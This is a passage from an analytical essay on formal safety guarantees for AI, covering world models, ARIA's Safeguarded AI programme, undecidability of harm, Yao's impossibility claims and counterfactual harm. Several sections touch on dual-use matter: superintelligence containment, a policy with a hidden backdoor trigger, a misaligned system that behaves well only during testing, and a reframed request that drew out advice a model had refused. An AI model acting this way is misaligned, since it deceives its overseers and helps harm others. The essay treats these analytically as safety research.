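where d is the distance to the obstacle, so that B is the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, with a braking rate of 8 m/s², B is 5 metres. After one second of full braking, the car has travelled 16 metres and slowed to 12 m/s. It is now 14 metres from the obstacle and needs 9 metres to stop, so B is still 5. A line of algebra confirms that B stays constant throughout any emergency stop. A car with a positive B can therefore always stop in time, and nobody has to go through the states one by one. But the proof still contains the number 8, and checking the algebra cannot show whether the brakes are that good.

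### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. It first aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a model and a specification. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams were to develop methods for numerical safety guarantees.

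The plan has since changed considerably. Dalrymple stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moved that £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

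ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of funding. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round teams can finish their work. It still hopes to apply the tools to energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The page also has a continuing call for proposals for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack the software.

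There is good evidence that proofs can work for software. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs have so far taken much more work as systems grow, and ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

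Software is also a favourable case for a world model. People design programming languages and processors, so they can describe how a program will run far more exactly than how a patient will respond to insulin. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of its work on physical systems. Even so, success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital's patients well enough.

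### A proof about the model

The main criticism of this view is that a proof covers the model and the specification, not the world where accidents happen. In its list of funded projects, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* itself describes a proof certificate as an argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. If the model leaves out black ice, or the specification leaves out a kind of harm, someone can get hurt even if the proof is flawless.

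Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into even formally verified software systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. They also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Specifications also have gaps. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so a good specification needs a detailed world model too. For harms that are hard to capture in a single definition, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. Ammann expects that as computers take over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme's work is to help people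 examine these specifications and assumptions.

#### Putting the error into the guarantee

Proponents reply that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, that probability is only about 37% after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% requires a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. The estimate is pessimistic, because many wrong predictions do no harm, but it shows how accurate a model may have to be.

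Somebody also has to know ε. With only a record of past predictions as evidence, showing with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free steps. That is 300 times as long as the period the guarantee covers. The ratio is the same for longer periods, so a 99% guarantee for one year would need about 300 years of error-free records, perhaps from many machines at once. Engineers who understand why a model works can often justify a small ε with far less data, but that again relies on expert knowledge.

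#### Watching for surprises

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If events contradict the model, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They add that users could approve a system for a limited period and verify it again afterwards, which keeps n small.

Monitoring helps most when the warning comes before the danger. A thermometer can show that the road may be icy while the car still has room to slow down. But if weak brakes can be detected only by braking hard, a driver who first brakes hard 30 metres from the obstacle learns that the model was wrong too late for any backup to prevent the crash.

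#### Whether anyone can do without a model

The more ambitious reply is that this criticism applies to every approach. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. They conclude that if nobody can write a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then ensuring this is presumably impossible in general.

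The point about assumptions is right, but the conclusion goes too far. The hospital that tested a tumour classifier on 1,000 records had no model of how tumours grow or how the classifier recognised them. It assumed only that future patients would resemble the patients in its records. That is also an assumption about the world and can be false, but it is much easier to state than a model of human physiology. Experts may still prefer the detailed model when they expect conditions to change, because old records alone don't show what will happen then.

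Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This partly answers the claim that the world is too chaotic for any model, but it doesn't show that people could obtain such a model in a form they can audit. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary accidents, since an insulin policy can harm a patient without being able to predict how the patient's body will respond.

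### How much of the objection remains

Holding this view means accepting the central point of the 2017 objection, because a world model is detailed knowledge of the problem, written down. A guarantee that depends on a model therefore requires a great deal of that knowledge, even if its user never sees a list of safe policies.

On this view, each user doesn't need to have the knowledge personally or know in advance which solutions are safe. A brake engineer can measure stopping distances once, and everyone who trains a driving policy for that car can use the result. Neither they nor the engineer has to work out which neural networks are safe, because a filter can check the actions of any network. Describing how a car brakes is a far smaller task than judging a million-weight network, and a computer can do much of the work of getting from the description to the judgement.

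That division of labour requires someone who can write the world model. It suits cars, water tanks and software, where engineers know the relevant limits or chose them. It offers much less to the employer who wants a fair way to predict aptitude. The employer's world model would be the distribution of aptitudes and résumé scores among applicants in each group. Finding the safe slopes from that distribution would be easy, so better methods of computing S would hardly help. But the employer has only a sample of past applicants, which a Seldonian safety test can already use directly.

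## The view that no general procedure can decide what is safe

An engineer with a perfect world model and an exact definition of harm could still be unable to compute the safe set S. Some computer scientists argue that this must happen when the feasible set includes every program a computer can run. Their argument would apply even if the engineer knew every relevant fact about brakes, patients or job applicants, so it goes further than the 2017 objection.

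### From halting to harm

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program with a given input eventually stops or runs forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time.

Suppose a procedure H could always correctly predict whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that applies H to its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. It runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. Whatever H predicts about this program is wrong, so H can't exist.

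Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to what they call the harming problem. They ask for a procedure that determines, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. Their proof that there is no such procedure has four steps:

1. Take any program P, together with its input.
2. Build an agent that first runs P in isolation, where P can't affect anything, and then carries out an action known to be harmful.
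3. The agent reaches the harmful action only if P stops. It therefore harms people exactly when P halts.
4. Apply the supposed procedure to this agent. Its answer reveals whether P halts. Since P could be any program, the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The agent can be very short and still be hard to judge. Suppose P goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The agent is then harmless if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, so proving the agent harmless would also prove the conjecture.

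If an agent is harmful, running it in a perfect simulator will eventually reveal the harm. But the simulation can't confirm that an agent is safe, because one that has run for a year without doing harm may still do harm a second later.

A cleverer definition of harm doesn't help, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain that it covers every yes-or-no question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It doesn't cover questions about the text of a program, such as how long the code is. The proof has the same form as before. The agent runs P and then behaves like some program that has the property in question, so deciding whether the agent has the property would reveal whether P stops. (If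 a program that runs forever and does nothing already has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it.)

Both results take the definition of harm as given and apply to computing S when the feasible set Θ contains every program. They don't rule out certifying a single solution. A single program on a single input either causes harm or doesn't, and it is often obvious which. For example, if P just prints "hello", the agent built from it is plainly harmful.

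Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can always contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They assume that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from the halting problem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. No procedure can predict, for every possible input, whether a machine that can run any program will do harm. But its owners could refuse some inputs or limit how long it runs. If they need to know only whether it causes harm within a million steps, they could find out by simulating those steps perfectly.

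### Refusing what cannot be certified

The proofs rule out a procedure that answers correctly for every program, but a user needs less than that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. A user who gives up completeness, which means approving every safe program, can still have a checker that never approves a dangerous one.

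A crude checker could approve only programs that contain no instruction to move the robot's arm. It would never approve a program that hits somebody with the arm, but it would reject a harmless program that searches forever for a whole number between 2 and 3 and would swing the arm only after finding one. A better checker could approve that program too, but no infallible checker can approve every harmless program. If one could, a user could solve the harming problem by running it alongside the simulator, because the checker would eventually approve any harmless program and the simulator would eventually expose any harmful one.

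Some safe programs will therefore never receive a certificate. The theorem does not show whether these are odd constructions that nobody needs or the most useful programs. This hardly matters for the hospital's tumour classifier, because it always finishes running and the safety test can judge it without a procedure that sorts all programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They doubt that this could help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need a general-purpose programming language, and its inputs would be as complicated as the world. The first reason is weak. Engineers wrote the verified operating system core from the HACMS programme in C, a general-purpose language, and could still prove things about it because they wrote that one program with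 a proof in mind. The second reason is more serious, since a proof about a machine that acts on the whole world needs a model of that world. But this difficulty comes from our limited knowledge of the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem could be solved.

They also concede that approximate answers are possible, so in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Anyone who uses a Seldonian algorithm already accepts such a rate, δ.

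### Building from parts with a proof

Melo and colleagues respond to undecidability by proposing that designers start from a few components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way would have the property, so designers would not have to train an arbitrary system and then try to verify it. For example, a network might output any number, although its user wants to read the output as a probability. If the designer adds a last step that replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, the output always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the network's weights.

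Halting is the property they most want to build in. An ordinary feed-forward neural network already has it, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and then stops. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, a computer can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output. A controller that reads two 10-bit sensor values has about a million possible inputs, which a computer can easily check. A network that reads a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, too many to ever check.

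Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking outputs as they occur. A program they call the judge examines each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. This method resembles the shield on the water tank and works with any network that always halts.

A system that halts can still cause harm. An insulin pump, for example, could deliver a fatal dose and then switch itself off. Melo and colleagues state that their constraint only makes alignment decidable and "does not guarantee their alignment". A guarantee also depends on the judge, which must determine from an input and an output whether the output is acceptable. They assume somebody has already written this judge, but judging an insulin dose requires knowledge of how the patient will respond. They also assume that every input has an acceptable output, but a car with weak brakes that is 30 metres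 from an obstacle may have none.

Loops weaken the guarantee further. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, but a programmer can build an agent that calls it in a loop forever. The judge may also approve ten insulin doses one at a time, even though taking all ten within an hour would be dangerous. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The judge would then have to assess the complete run instead of each output separately.

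Their proposal is a way to certify solutions. It gives designers a supply of systems whose outputs the judge accepts, and nobody has to classify the systems outside that supply. Whoever writes the judge must define harm.

### Decidable but expensive

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is decidable for them. A program with M bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2ᴹ states. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat forever. With 20 bits, this check takes about a million steps. With a million bits, far less than a phone has, the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to limit systems so that checking them takes at most about 2⁸⁰ steps.

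Finite memory thus makes the task possible, but it still takes a lot of computation. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) studied how much it takes for robots that explore unknown ground. Agents that explore without a mentor can fall into traps, and one protection is to go only where they can get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the robot, it can return to its starting point with at least a required probability, such as 98%. They proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, like the general chance-constrained problem.

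The proof turns a logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is to work out whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". On the map, the robot's way home leads through one room per clause. Each room has three doors, one for each part of the clause, and a door opens only if its part is true. The robot doesn't know which letters are true, so it can hope to return only if some choice opens a door in every room. With 50 letters, there are about 10¹⁵ choices.

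The hard part of this proof is deciding whether a return is possible at all, however unlikely, which is different from requiring a 98% chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel also let the robot stay where it is, so it can always be safe by never leaving home. The printed proof most directly shows that it is hard to check whether the policy of leaving home is safe. The theorem is about computing S, or at least determining whether S is empty, but its proof is also relevant to certifying a single solution.

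In the same paper, Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the difficulty by using a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm calculates the chance of returning as if each move had its average chance of success, then subtracts a penalty wherever the terrain is uncertain. They prove that the result never overstates the true chance of returning, given the robot's beliefs about the terrain. Every policy that meets the condition is therefore safe, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. In one small example, the method estimated the risk of getting stuck at twice the real risk.

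They tested the algorithm in a simulation with elevation data from a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could go down steep slopes but couldn't climb back up them. Although the general problem is NP-hard, planning each step took about six seconds with a required return probability of 98%, compared with 1.6 seconds for a rover without the safety condition. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, while the safe one reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much.

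### Yao's impossibility claims

Yao (2025) is much more pessimistic in the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, which presents five "pillars of impossibility" and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The pillar most relevant to guarantees is a theorem that verifying whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if one easily checked counterexample can prove that the answer is no. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most researchers believe that no fast method solves all cases of them.

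Yao's proof turns a logical formula, such as "A or not B or C", into a policy whose inputs are the possible choices of true and false for the formula's letters. The policy acts harmfully exactly when the formula comes out false. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every choice, and deciding this for every formula is coNP-complete. The theorem takes the definition of harm as given and concerns certifying one solution, so it could be a problem even for an algorithm that never computes S.

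#### How much error the theorem allows

Yao writes that the result holds "even for non-zero error tolerances". The theorem behind this claim covers only tolerances smaller than the smallest non-zero error rate a policy can have. If a policy has 100 bits of input and all inputs are equally likely, that rate is about 10⁻³⁰. A policy with a lower error rate makes no errors, so meeting such a tolerance requires perfect safety.

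Yao also claims that, for sufficiently complex systems, the theorem covers the tolerance people would demand of powerful AI, about one failure in a billion. This seems backwards, because the smallest possible error rate shrinks as the input gets longer. The theorem therefore covers only smaller and smaller tolerances, and moves further from one in a billion.

A user who accepts a 5% chance of a mistaken approval could instead check that the policy's failure rate is below one in a billion. They would test it on about three billion randomly chosen cases and approve it only if none caused harm. The test is enormous, and it works only if the cases resemble those the policy will be used on. But as with the hospital's safety test, the number of cases required doesn't grow with the size of the network or the length of the input.

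#### Two kinds of worst case

A result like Yao's describes how long a method takes on the hardest possible problem. Worst-case hardness means that no known fast method works for every formula, but a particular formula may still be easy to check. For example, a reader can see at once that a formula beginning "A or not A or" is always true, even if it has a thousand letters and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible choices of true and false.

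*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) interprets Yao's result more cautiously, as showing that verification is coNP-complete in some settings, and lists similar results about computational difficulty. Verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. Checking a system against a rule in temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, and researchers think such problems can be harder still. Yet the rule for the water tank was in temporal logic, and the computer had to handle only 602 states.

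Yao anticipates the objection and answers that worst cases matter more for advanced AI. A capable system with the wrong goals would search for rare situations in which it could cause harm, it might behave well only during testing, and a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to worry about the worst input a policy could meet, and they weaken the case for testing on random inputs, but they don't show that the policy itself is among the hardest to check. For the braking car, one line of algebra covers every speed and distance, including the most dangerous ones.

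The two kinds of worst case can coincide if someone designs a policy to resist checking. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger that nobody can find without breaking a secret code. No efficient checker could determine whether such a policy is safe, but a cautious one could refuse to approve it. Refusal becomes a problem only if every useful policy is just as hard to check, and Yao's theorem doesn't establish that.

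#### Whether safe policies are too rare to find

Another of Yao's pillars is the claim that S, the set of safe policies, has measure zero among all neural networks of a common type, meaning that it takes up no volume in the space of possible weights, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Training would then almost never find a safe policy. The proof sketch argues that a tiny change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but this is true only at the boundary of S. In the résumé example, a line with a slope of 1 stays safe when the slope changes slightly, because every slope between 0.95 and 1.05 is safe.

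Yao's own experiment also shows that safe policies can be rare but still possible to find. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, a random search would almost certainly have found none.

Yao starts with the "Enumeration Paradox", which is about defining harm. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet they could teach a machine to be safe only with examples that cover all those rules. This would be a problem for a user who had to write a complete rulebook, but less of one for a medical researcher who limits one harm by labelling the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low.

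### Advice that helps both sides

A solution can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to checking it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) begins with two requests to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the researchers asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they wrote that a coworker might be planning this against them and asked what to expect, it described several tactics. Someone who wanted to upset a coworker could use the same answer. Mattsson and colleagues asked whether a cleverer adviser could always find advice that helps only the person with good intentions.

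The model is a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI adviser with unlimited computing power can help, but both players see its advice.

Suppose the defender can guard one of two sites. An attack on a guarded site does no damage, while an attack on an unguarded one causes a loss of 3 at site A and 1 at site B. The AI advises guarding A three quarters of the time, because the average loss is then 0.75 whichever site the attacker chooses. The attacker does best by making the defender's two options equally bad. If he attacks A with probability q, the defender's average loss is 1 − q when guarding A and 3q when guarding B. These are equal when q is 1/4.

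In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is working out which ones to use. The attacker can learn this from the defender's best strategy. She uses the options that it gives a probability above zero, and he should consider the ones that do the most damage against it. He then has to solve a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. This step requires the game to be free of certain ties, as almost all games are.

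The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as linear equations of this kind. Under that assumption, these three conditions can't all hold:

- In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't compute his.
- The advice is public, and neither player has a secret key for reading it.

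This theorem is about what the safe set S contains. If harm means enabling the attacker to compute his best strategy in every such game, then S contains no public adviser that is always as helpful as possible to the defender. It does contain an adviser that says nothing, if the attacker can't compute that strategy without help. The theorem doesn't show that it is hard to define this harm or to certify that a particular adviser avoids it.

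That last proviso matters, because the AI's advice makes a difference only if the attacker needs it. Computers can solve games of this kind in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. The theorem is informative only if solving the whole game is still harder than solving linear equations, in the sense that the work can't be divided among many processors as efficiently. Researchers believe this but haven't proved it. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a version with a larger gap in difficulty. In that version, the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and both players' best strategies depend on whether an exactly equal division exists. With hundreds of resources, this can be very hard to find out, but the defender's best strategy reveals the answer.

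The conflict also weakens when the AI can choose which facts to reveal. In another example, the world is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the state, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as without advice. If it announces the state only when this helps her, her average payoff rises to 3/4, and the attacker learns nothing he can use.

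The AI could also learn who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues note that companies already restrict early access to some of their most capable models to approved users, and that an AI could encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. The AI could also ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer, such as what the coworker has already done. But an attacker can make up an answer, or behave well for several conversations until the advice he wants is valuable enough to justify the effort.

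## Whether people can define and recognise harm

The Seldonian safety test, the world models and the undecidability proofs all take a definition of harm as given. Thomas and colleagues can ask little of the user because they assume people recognise harm when they see it. This is true of some harms, but for others even a complete record of events would not show whether harm had occurred.

Harm is relatively easy to recognise in blood sugar records, because two researchers who apply the same threshold to the same patient's record will mark the same days as harmful. The UMass Amherst group adds that users could label simulated outcomes as well as recorded ones. It also hopes that later interfaces will let people define harm through speech, conversation or demonstrations of good behaviour.

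A low blood sugar reading doesn't show that the insulin dose was to blame, because the patient may have skipped lunch. Labelling the reading as harm records only that something bad happened, but people who ask whether a treatment harmed someone usually also want to know what would have happened without it.

### Worse off than otherwise

Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula. It starts with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients, and two treatments for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of those 20% would have died without treatment.

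| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

The survival rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. Their measure of harm captures this difference:

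harm = average of max( 0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome) )

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the default action is a baseline the user chooses, such as no treatment. Swapping the two terms gives the benefit. Average benefit minus average harm always equals the difference in average outcomes, which is 30 percentage points for both treatments. An algorithm that uses only average outcomes therefore ranks the two treatments equally.

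Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting an extra penalty for harm from the objective. They tried this on a model of the psychiatric drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. In the model, a lower dose reduced harm by 90% and effectiveness by only 2% compared with the most effective dose. However, the calculation relies on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which trials of this kind don't observe.

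### What to compare with

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different definition. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below a default level of wellbeing.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues' test for causation involves more than asking what would have happened otherwise. They use a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Their test allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

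Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its passenger, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. But if the car's only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured him more seriously, they say it did not "strictly" harm him. Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the alert is counted as an alternative and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him, even though the log of the crash is the same.

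The two definitions use different baselines. Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with what one chosen default action would have produced. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing and consider every alternative the modeller includes.

Each group has examples that challenge the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula of Richens and colleagues implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the formula does find harm if the default is "no treatment".

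In return, they describe an officer who does not rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded if one holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire. Considering every alternative also makes treatment 1 in the example above harmful, because 16% of patients die on it but would have survived on treatment 2.

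Both groups leave the choice of default to the user and regard this as an advantage. For a user who has to write down a harm measure, this agreement matters more than these puzzles. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed if tips are the norm, as in the United States, but not in countries where waiters don't expect them. So before users can recognise harm in an event, they have to decide what the person could reasonably expect, and people who agree about every fact may disagree about that.

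### A harm that no trial can measure

After the user chooses a baseline, someone still has to find out what would have happened under it. Occasionally this is easy. Suppose Alice's AI assistant makes her investment twenty times larger, and she loses $2,000. If her trades are too small to move the market, anyone can calculate from the market's records that she would have lost $100 without the increase, so the assistant cost her $1,900.

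Medicine is different, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, explains what this means for a trial in which half of the people do well with a change and half do well without it. Applied to a treatment, the same results could come from either of these populations:

| Type of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | 50% | 0% |
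| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 50% |

Suppose a treatment does nothing in one population, where half of the patients recover with or without it. In a second population, it saves half of the patients and harms the other half. A trial in either population would find a 50% recovery rate in both arms. Recruiting a million more patients would make these estimates more precise, but wouldn't show whether the treatment harms anyone.

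This is a more serious obstacle than a shortage of data. When the hospital's tumour classifier failed its safety test, more records could show whether it was safe. Here, even unlimited data would show only that the share of harmed patients is between 0% and 50%.

Data do rule out some possibilities. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

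The proportion of patients harmed can't exceed p₀, the recovery rate without treatment, because a harmed patient would have recovered untreated. It also can't exceed 1 − p₁, the proportion who don't recover when treated, because a harmed patient is one of them. If the recovery rate is lower with treatment, the proportion harmed is at least the size of that fall, p₀ − p₁, because the rate can fall only if the treatment harms somebody.

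Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment. The share harmed by the treatment could then be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The treatment might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or save 50% and harm 40%. Both would produce the same trial results, but many doctors would prescribe the first treatment and hesitate over the second.

In the example from Richens and colleagues, 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with either treatment, so the share harmed by each treatment must be between 0% and 20%. The true figures, 0% for the first and 10% for the second, both lie in that range, and a trial could not tell the treatments apart. Richens and colleagues accept that outcome data alone can't determine the harm, and suggest using the upper limit when nobody knows the causal mechanism. A Seldonian safety test could do the same, because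 it can estimate both recovery rates. But the upper limit is 20% for both treatments, so it gives the doctor no reason to prefer the first. A test that used the upper limit could certify that a treatment harms at most 5% of patients only if at most 5% recovered without treatment or at least 95% recovered with it.

#### Narrowing the range

Kallus shows how to get tighter limits by calculating them separately for each group of people with the same known characteristics and then averaging the results.

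Suppose half of the patients in the previous trial carry a genetic marker. Among carriers, 80% recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment, so the treatment harms between 20% and 40% of them. Among the others, 20% recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment, so it harms between 0% and 20% of them. The overall recovery rates are still 50% and 60%, but the results now show that the treatment harms between 10% and 30% of all patients. If doctors treat only the patients without the marker, the overall recovery rate rises to 70%, and the treatment may harm nobody.

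Kallus proves that data determine the exact share of people harmed by a switch from one treatment to another, rather than a range, only if, for practically every combination of characteristics, at least one of the two treatments gives everyone with those characteristics the same outcome.

He also applied the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms, and measured whether they found work within six months. Replacing private with public counselling slightly improved the average result, so a government might well make the change. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero without information about the participants, but with that information it was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have been harmed. The participants' characteristics narrowed the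 range of possible shares only somewhat, and nobody could have listed the people harmed.

The evidence is fairly strong for those participants because the experiment randomly assigned them to programmes with known probabilities. A poor model of their characteristics would therefore make the limits looser but not false. Other job seekers may respond differently.

#### Data that look the same

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, for every objective based on observed outcomes there is some change in circumstances after which pursuing it leads to needless harm, even if the algorithm is retrained after the change. This seems to be a problem for any harm measure based on observed outcomes.

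The proof uses environments that produce identical data but contain different amounts of harm. An algorithm that reasons about what would have happened can't use the data to tell them apart either, so it avoids the harm only if somebody gives it the correct causal model. The theorem is therefore a good argument that avoiding this kind of harm requires detailed knowledge of the problem. The 2017 objection was that computing the safe set also requires such knowledge.

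### The case against the counterfactual definition

Perhaps users shouldn't try to limit this kind of harm if nobody can measure it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*) give several reasons for that conclusion but say they promote neither side. They compare counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A doctor causes interventionist harm by giving a patient a treatment that makes outcomes worse, on average, for people with the same known characteristics. A suitable experiment can reveal this.

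They also object that more people will generally die under policies designed to limit counterfactual harm. Take the treatment that raises recovery from 50% to 60%, and suppose that patients who don't recover die. A doctor who thinks killing one patient is twice as bad as failing to save another would withhold the treatment if it killed more than 10% of patients. Ten more patients in every hundred would then die. The doctor may accept this, on the view that some deaths are worse than others, but a health service that adopts the policy should know about the extra deaths.

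Nobody can check afterwards whether such a policy worked, either. A patient's record shows only one outcome, so except in extreme cases it doesn't show whether they were the type of patient the treatment would save or the type it would kill. Sarvet and Stensrud go further and say there is no direct evidence that patients divide into such types.

Analysts can also deal with a range such as 0% to 40% in different ways. A cautious analyst could prepare for the worst case, while another could minimise the largest possible regret. They may recommend different treatments even if they have the same data and agree about how bad each kind of death is.

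Medical ethics offers some support for the interventionist definition. Doctors often have two accepted treatments with equal average results. Some patients would do better on one and some on the other, but a doctor can meet the standard of due care by prescribing either.

#### Whether anything gets missed

Mueller and Pearl, who defend counterfactual analysis, objected that the interventionist approach can overlook a deadly treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer using Mueller and Pearl's example. In an experiment, a treatment reduced deaths among men by 28 percentage points. Combining the experiment with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment proves that 21% of men would die with it but live without it, which the experiment's average result does not show.

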